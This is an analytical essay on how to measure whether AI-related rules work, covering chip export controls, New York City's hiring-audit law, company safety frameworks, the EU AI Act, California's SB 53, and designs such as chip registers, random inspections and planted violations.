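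Output counted as Chinese also includes foreign work. According to Miller, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei until 2024, and was a larger supplier than China's own factories. Those chips are evidence that the controls leaked, not that China is self-sufficient. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

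Rising output wouldn't prove that the controls caused it either. China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, already made technological self-reliance a national priority, so some of the subsidies would have come anyway. The controls probably increased them, but only the support beyond what Beijing was already planning counts as an effect of the controls.

### Research spending and patents

Researchers could in principle separate the effect of the controls from that of the general subsidies by comparing Chinese chip companies that the US government has restricted with unrestricted ones. They would check whether research spending and patents grew faster or more slowly at the restricted companies. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found restrictions seem to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

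Higher research spending is ambiguous evidence of progress, however. A company that has to reinvent a machine it used to buy will spend more on research and file more patents, even if it ends up with a worse machine several years later. The extra spending is partly a cost of the controls. Patent counts are also easy to inflate when officials reward companies for filing.

Comparing restricted companies with unrestricted ones is also unreliable. The US government restricts the companies it considers most capable, and those might have grown fastest anyway. Unrestricted companies may gain orders from the restricted ones and share in the same subsidies, so their growth doesn't show what would have happened without the controls.

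Small samples make it hard to detect harm. Suppose researchers compare 15 restricted companies with 15 others, and a company's patent growth typically differs from its group's average by 40 percentage points. The difference between the two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 29 points. If the controls had cut patent growth by 20 points, the study would probably report no significant harm. That result would be compatible with serious damage, no effect, or a benefit.

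### What would change each side's mind

Supporters' best evidence comes from the controls on chipmaking machines. The ban on EUV sales held, since a 165-ton machine that only one company makes is hard to smuggle, and China's factories produce a few percent as much AI computing power as American companies sell. That low output also limits how far the chip controls can backfire, because Huawei gains customers when Nvidia leaves but can't make enough chips to serve them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* adds that the purpose of the controls is to limit China's AI, and that training a leading model could take millions of chips by 2030, compared with about 25,000 for GPT-4. A shortage that delays Chinese developers by a month or two today could then keep them out of the largest training runs.

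Critics can reply that just over four years of controls on both chips and chipmaking machines have left Chinese models only months behind, and that the promised larger effect is always still to come. Beijing also answered the controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths that many other industries need, according to the Asia Society. If the aim was a lasting lead, a delay of a few months may not be worth a protected home market for Huawei and a trade war over minerals.

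Supporters of the controls should change their minds if China's output of AI chips, measured in computing power and made without smuggled parts or foreign memory, grows faster than American output for several years in a row. They should also change their minds if Chinese models keep pace while the gap in compute widens, because compute would then matter less than the policy assumes. Falling prices for smuggled Nvidia chips would be another warning if buyers had stopped paying extra because Huawei's chips were good enough.

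Critics of the controls should change their minds if Chinese factories still produce only a few percent as much as American companies in 2028 or 2029, despite having had the home market almost to themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's cumulative output to remain modest in those years. It would also count against the critics if Chinese models fell further behind after the November 2026 limits on renting chips, but only if the downloadable models of unrestricted American companies didn't fall behind as well. Researchers would still have to work out whether the rental limits or the crackdown on distillation, which began at about the same time, had caused the change.

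## Do the AI rules already in force change what companies do?

Chip controls restrict a product that analysts can count. Most rules now in force for companies that develop or use AI instead require documents, such as bias audits, safety plans and summaries of training data. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has published the right document (*paper compliance*), but they can't infer from this whether it has changed anything else it does.

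### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or sort job applicants. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of such software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

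The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep the tool, as long as it doesn't break other laws against discrimination.

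For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to candidates in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

Some of the missing notices were probably lawful. Employers may send the notice by post or email, and the students would not have received one because they did not apply for any jobs. A missing audit is lawful if the employer doesn't use a covered tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs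 an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Other employers may have broken the law because they didn't know about it, hadn't yet found an auditor, or had an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document is a violation. The invented figures below describe three groups of 100 employers that would look the same to the students.

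| | Few employers want the tools | Most users ignore the law | Most users give up the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use a covered tool without the law | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Use one now | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| Publish an audit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compliance among users | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Gave up a tool because of the law | 0 | 0 | 75 |

There is some evidence for the last column. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that others avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and a lawyer told Law360 that some of his clients had decided the tools weren't worth using in the city. These anecdotes don't show how many employers did the same, but they do show that a count of published audits can miss changes in behaviour,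 because an employer that stops using the tools has no audit to publish.

None of these studies measured who got the jobs, and even a count of abandoned tools would not show whether hiring became fairer. An employer that gives up its software goes back to human reviewers, who may be more or less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### Which audits employers publish

The published audits are a poor guide to the tools in use. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a good reason, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected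 candidates win a much more expensive lawsuit. If employers with bad results don't publish them, the published ratios could improve from year to year without any tool becoming fairer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. More than half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier finding than it seems to, because an audit usually reports many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

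The ratios are also uncertain, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio is 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

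Some auditors tested tools on invented data, including scores from a random-number generator, instead of data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real applicants, and the city sets no standards for it. Such an audit may therefore comply with the law, unlike the pollution readings that auditors invented in Gujarat, but it does not show how the tool treats people.

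Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but they found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them. The law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, moved the reports to a page the researchers missed, or broken the law.

### What the city's inspectors found

The New York state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. The small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were obeying it.

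The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and the department's one was among them, its detection rate was about 6%. But Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that all 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published audits. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the department catches employers that publish none, which it would have had to look for elsewhere.

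The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had looked at so few employers that this means little. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division. If many more employers publish audits in 2027, stricter enforcement would be a likely reason, but researchers would still not know whether hiring had changed.

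### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024 that the White House had drawn up, including testing models for dangers and protecting their weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

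A company that scored zero may still have acted, because a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments asks for public reporting. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have excellent security but keep the details private so as not to help thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own.

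The scores also can't show whether the promises made a difference. Wang and colleagues searched for anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first seven did not sign until July, so a company could earn points for something it did before promising to. There are no scores for similar companies that never signed.

The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, and the earliest signatories tended to score higher than later ones. As with the IMF treaty, the companies keenest to sign may already have been doing most of what they promised. But researchers studying the treaty at least had decades of data from before and after countries signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they changed after making a commitment, but this would help only if outsiders could check those reports.

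### Promises that companies rewrite

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks describing the tests they will run on a new model and what they will do if it proves dangerous. A company can avoid breaking a commitment by removing it from the framework first. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

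Companies usually publish a summary of their revisions, but for 64% of the significant changes it did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. This was true of 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. For 30% of the significant changes, the summary did not mention the change at all. Someone who relied on a company's summaries, or who judged it only by how well it kept its current promises, could therefore miss a weakening of its commitments.

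The 75% figure may be somewhat too high, because a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weaker. A Claude model did the first round of coding, even though the sample includes the framework of Anthropic, which develops Claude. Zhu checked about a third of the results individually, but no other person coded them independently. The study also measures wording rather than practice, and a company may weaken a promise but keep running the same tests, or keep a strict promise in writing and ignore it.

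### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission could not enforce this requirement until 2 August 2026. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models.

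This suggests that a duty without penalties achieved little at first, much like the insider-trading laws that nobody enforced. But some of the missing summaries were not yet due, because developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models already on the market when the duty began. Developers also had little time to prepare, since the Commission published the required form only nine days before the duty began.

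The five summaries are a useful baseline for measuring what enforcement adds. If many more have appeared since August 2026, the reason may be the threat of fines, the approaching deadline for older models, or pressure from copyright holders. Publishing a summary is also only compliance on paper. Summaries are mainly meant to help people such as authors enforce their rights, so evidence of a real effect would be successful claims that relied on them, or developers that stopped using material they would otherwise have had to disclose.

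### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

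Most of these companies would probably have published frameworks without the law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the law's text, which says that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that developers that already include the required information in the documents they release with their models would count as complying with that part of the law. Near-perfect compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the law had an effect, as it was with Russia's Kyoto target.

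SB 53 could still stop developers from abandoning their frameworks when competition gets tougher, but it does little to stop them from weakening those frameworks. The bill sets no standards for what developers disclose, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers must justify any material change within 30 days but, as Zhu points out, they need not list each commitment they altered. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required audits.

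The clearest sign of an effect so far is a change in paperwork. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic issued four versions of a separate compliance framework, in which it promises to explain material changes within 30 days. The wording is almost the same as in SB 53, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have chosen it without the law. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the earlier texts.

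A before-and-after comparison of safety practices would be hard to interpret even if somebody had the data. SB 53 took effect within months of the European duties, and the largest developers are subject to both. Their models were also becoming more capable, which would have led some of them to test more even without a law.

SB 53's least familiar duties are also the hardest to observe. Large developers must send the state confidential quarterly reports on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and the law doesn't require an outside evaluator to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate these risks, but argues that it has little incentive to, because officials could later use the written record against it. That is plausible for claims that an accident might expose, but less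 convincing for a test that a developer skipped without any visible consequence. The number of incident reports will also be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

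## How should a future AI rule be set up so that its effect can be measured?

The AI laws now in force mostly produce documents, and hardly anyone collected data beforehand that would show whether companies changed their behaviour. A government can plan the measurement while it drafts a rule, such as a limit on large training runs, a duty to test models for dangers before release, or an international agreement restricting the most advanced AI development.

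### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Some people in Washington and the AI industry want to "pace" AI, or control how fast it develops. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what that would mean in practice. If a rule's aim is vague, supporters and critics can always pick outcomes that support their view. Before the rule takes effect, officials should publish the outcome they will measure and the result that would count as failure. The thresholds in this table are only examples.

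| Rule | Outcome to measure | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on large training runs | How far the best models lag behind a forecast made before the rule | Less than three months' delay after two years |
| Duty to test models before release | Serious flaws that outside testers find after release, with the same effort each time | No fewer flaws than at developers the duty doesn't yet cover |
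| International agreement | Share of registered chips that inspectors cannot account for | More than 1%, or a single large undeclared data centre |

If researchers don't choose the quantity they want to estimate before seeing the data, they can switch between several, which makes false findings more likely, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). If a rule has no effect and officials test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant.

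The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026 but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), so outsiders can't check the results against a target that officials set beforehand.

### Data from before the rule

The baseline should start before the government announces the rule, because companies may rush to finish training runs once they know a limit is coming. Some developers have begun to publish suitable data. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a history of the company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published the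 same kind of data for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Pretraining loss would be a poor outcome measure on its own, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into that stage, and an evaluator who measured only loss would miss the shift.

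Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. The baseline should therefore include several measures, and the rule should not limit all of them. Three candidates from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* are how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power.

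Officials also need a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends when there is no comparison group. But Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss data over roughly the past year. If progress would have kept accelerating without the rule, a straight-line forecast would be too low and would make the rule look less effective than it was. Publishing a range of forecasts in advance would at least stop officials from later choosing the one that makes the rule look best.

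### A register and a random sample

To interpret a count of violations, officials need to know how many chips or data centres could have been involved. A register listing each advanced chip's serial number and owner would supply the total for chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, set one up. Officials could record chips at the factory, since fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A list of leading AI developers would not be enough, because the five best-resourced ones together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate.

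Inspectors usually go where they suspect a violation, which catches more offenders but doesn't show how common violations are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 data centres break a rule. Inspectors with good tips might visit 50 and find 15 offenders, or 30% of those visited. If they visit 200 at random, they should find about four, or 2%, which is the true rate. Governments need both kinds of inspection but should report the results separately.

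Avellar and Grunewald also propose a cheaper random check. Officials would pick a serial number from the register and give the chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This shouldn't be a great burden, since data centres already remove faulty chips, and one American supercomputing centre replaces about 0.45% of its chips a year.

Even a small sample could do a lot to settle the argument about smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, about 3.3% of the roughly 20 million in the world. If 3.3% of registered chips were missing, 200 random requests should find six or seven of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.1%. Finding seven would give a 95% interval of 1.4% to 7%, almost as wide as Epoch AI's own range, but 2,000 requests would narrow it to about 2.5–4%. Officials would have to follow up each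 case, because some chips would be late for innocent reasons and a missing chip is not necessarily in China.

### What 200 clean inspections show

Now suppose inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen sites and find no violations. If a share p of all sites break the rule, the chance that all 200 are clean is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

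The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inspections. This holds only if the sample comes from a complete list of sites, owners can't clean up before the inspectors arrive, and the inspectors would recognise any violation. If they notice only a share d of violations, the bound must be divided by d.

| Chance that inspectors notice a violation | Upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
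| 50% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.9% |

The bound also applies to sites rather than chips. If the biggest data centres are the most likely to break the rule, 1.5% of sites could hold far more than 1.5% of the chips. Inspectors can avoid this by making each site's chance of selection proportional to its size.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a similar check on developers. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips and publish a summary every two weeks, showing how much computing power went into making models more capable. The summary would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says serve other purposes, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power, and an outside auditor would verify it. Even if the auditor found all 30 correctly labelled, up to 9.5% of the computing power the company had labelled as serving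 other purposes could still be mislabelled. Repeating the check would lower that limit, though more slowly if the same long projects kept being chosen.

### Testing the inspectors

Inspectors may often miss violations, and how often they do is usually unknown. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but say their ratings are based on judgement rather than testing.

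Officials could measure the detection rate by planting violations. With the owner's agreement, they could move registered chips to an undeclared building, replace servers with replicas, or label a training job as customer service in a company's logs. Inspectors would know that some violations were planted but not which ones. If they found 12 out of 20, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. The upper bound from the 200 clean inspections would then rise from 1.5% to 2.5%, or to about 4% if the detection rate were only 36%.

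The main weakness of planting violations is that they may be easier to spot than real ones, because a smuggler with millions of dollars at stake will probably try harder to avoid detection than an official running a test. The measured detection rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate for real violations.

### Reports from staff

Some violations leave little for an inspector to see. If a developer skips a required safety test, perhaps only a few employees will know. A rule should protect employees from dismissal and lawsuits if they report violations to the regulator, and let them include confidential information in their reports. Rewards may help too, since the detection of insider trading seems to have risen after the SEC began paying informants. New protections will probably increase the number of reports even if violations are falling, so the protections should start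 well before the rule's other requirements do.

Staff reports also help estimate how many violations remain undetected. Suppose inspectors discover 20 illegal shipments, employees report 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The employees reported a quarter of the inspectors' cases. If they reported a quarter of all cases, there were 60 in total, and 30 remain undetected. This assumes that employees were no more likely to report a case the inspectors found than one the inspectors missed. If both groups tend to find the most careless smugglers, the true total is higher.

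### Starting at different times

Starting a rule at different times for different developers would give researchers an unaffected group for comparison. When the petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool, users in the United States, Britain and Canada got access 11 weeks before users in Australia, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) could use Australian petitions for comparison. A government could phase in a testing requirement the same way, drawing lots to decide which developers start first.

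When a rule starts at different times for different developers, comparing a newly covered developer with one already covered can hide the rule's effect. Suppose a duty adds ten tests per model in a developer's first six months and 20 after that. One developer starts in January and another in July. Both increase their testing by ten tests per model between the first and second halves of the year, so comparing them would suggest that the duty had no effect on the July developer. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of AI adoption at a company's branches, describes this bias and uses a method that allows for it. The simplest solution is to compare each developer only with those the rule doesn't yet cover.

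Random start dates are especially useful when a rule covers few companies. If one of five developers is randomly chosen to start early, there is a one-in-five chance that it will show the biggest change even if the rule has no effect. If all five start one after another in random order, there are 120 possible orders, so luck is an unlikely explanation if only the real order matches the timing of the changes. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) develops related methods for estimating the effect on a single company, but no method can compensate for having so few comparisons. Researchers can get more data by studying individual projects or data centres, as long as companies can't shift work between them.

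Staggering a limit on dangerous training runs is a bad idea, because developers who are still exempt could gain a lead or cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A government could instead apply the limit to everyone at once and randomise when each developer's inspections begin. This would measure the added effect of inspections, but not the effect of the limit itself.

### When a single violation matters

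Suppose each of five developers has a 50% chance of crossing a limit over some period if there is no rule and a 10% chance if there is one, and that they decide independently.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violators | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one violator | 1 − 0.5^5 = 97% | 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% |

The expected number of violators falls by 80%, but the chance that nobody crosses the limit is only 59%. To cut the chance of any violation to 10%, the rule would have to reduce each developer's chance of crossing the limit to about 2%.

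The average is the right measure when each violation adds a similar amount of harm, as with biased hiring tools or smuggled chips. The chance of at least one violation matters more when the first does most of the damage, as it could if a developer created a system that nobody can control, or if thieves stole a dangerous model and published it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed at uncontrollable systems, would require continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. That level of monitoring would be hard to justify for hiring tools.

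The independence assumption matters here. If competition meant that either all five developers crossed the limit or none did, the chance of at least one violation would fall by the full 80%, from 50% to 10%. Real developers are probably somewhere between independence and this extreme, since each is more likely to cross if it thinks a rival has.

A clean record is weak evidence about a rule of this kind. If five developers go three years without a violation, the formula used for the 200 inspections, applied to these 15 developer-years, gives an upper bound of 18% on each developer's yearly chance of a violation. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation among the five in the following year would be 63%. Officials would learn more from near misses, planted violations and staff reports than from waiting for a disaster.

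### Secret projects

Random inspections cover only the places on the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they relied heavily on mechanistic inspections of facilities. The problem is harder for AI if a dangerous model needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that one proposed check on how chips are used would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters.

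Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. At 40% of full speed, 8,000 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^26. If a register missed 1.5% of the world's AI computing power, the missing 300,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for more than 30 such projects.

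Governments could look for undeclared data centres by their heat and electricity use, but they would need to know how often these signs are wrong. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres that weren't trying to hide it, but found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 facilities are secretly training models, and a test is right 95% of the time both for those facilities and for the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the facilities that are training models and about 50 that aren't, so five out of six alarms would be false. Such a test would help inspectors decide where to look but wouldn't prove a violation.

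### Fixed limits and borrowed time

A fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed one such threshold by the end of 2028. A growing number of regulated models would not show that the rule was having a bigger effect. More efficient training reduces the number of models covered, since developers can build equally capable models without reaching the threshold. Every developer could then comply with a rule that no longer restrained anyone. Evaluators should therefore track what models can do at every level of training compute, including just below the threshold.

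Some rules are meant only to delay AI progress. Dean and Larsen propose that each company spend no more than 15% of its computing power on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Researchers can measure a delay by comparing the rate of progress before and after a limit. Suppose a capability score rose by two points a month before the limit and by 1.5 points a month afterwards. In a year under the limit it would gain 18 points, which would have taken nine months at the old rate, so the limit would have delayed progress by three months.

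The usefulness of a delay depends on what people do with the time. If researchers need 12 months to develop a way of monitoring a dangerous kind of model, and the limit postpones that model from month 10 to month 13, the delay is very useful. If they need 18 months, it is too short. Officials should set a target for the safety work as well as the delay, and check that the limit hasn't slowed the safety work too.

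### What governments could collect now

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten ways to verify chip exports, each of which governments could introduce within about a year. BIS already knows from licence applications and export filings which buyers received how many chips, but these records cover shipments, not what each site holds today. Only data centres in a special approval programme have to keep inventories and report twice a year. Extending that requirement to other large buyers would begin to build a register, and auditors could trace a random sample of chips through invoices and shipping records. Forged documents would defeat such checks, so officials would also need to inspect some of the chips in person.

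A server at a known location can also help locate a chip by sending it a message, because the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work on chips in transit or in warehouses, where Nvidia says many of Megaspeed's chips were. Smugglers may also be able to fake the delay.

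The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who sponsored the bill says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

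If location checks begin only when a new law takes effect, nobody will know how many chips were already missing. BIS could start random return requests now to provide a baseline. Voluntary tracking would be a poor substitute, because buyers who have diverted chips won't sign up for it.

An AI treaty would need more than location data, and some of the technology isn't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Governments that want to evaluate an agreement before the 2030s will have to rely on inspections, company logs and staff reports.

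### Cost, privacy and secrecy

On-site inspections are expensive, and BIS is short of money and staff, although the Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027. Inspecting at random also means spending part of that budget on companies that have probably done nothing wrong. Sampling keeps the cost manageable, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of inspections, not the number of sites. If 200 random inspections find no violations, the upper bound on the share of sites breaking the rule is about 1.5%, whether there are 5,000 sites or 50,000.

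Privacy is a bigger problem for company logs than for chip locations. Dean and Larsen's logs would identify users and sometimes include their conversations with a model. Auditors checking how a company divides its computing power could usually work with each job's type, number of hours and customer code, and ask for the content of only a small random sample of jobs. The sample would still expose some private conversations, so a government should say in advance who may see them and for how long.

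Developers also worry about helping competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would do so, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Letting outside evaluators see the detailed records and publish only totals, perhaps after a delay, would remove much of this problem. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, according to its chief executive (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Six AI companies have also accepted audits under a voluntary accord with the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

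Secrecy makes the choice of auditor more important, because outsiders can't check the auditor's work. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error in a company's figures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, a company that reported using 15% of its computing power on improving models might be using 21%, well over the cap. An auditor whose income depends on the company has little reason to look for the difference. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.
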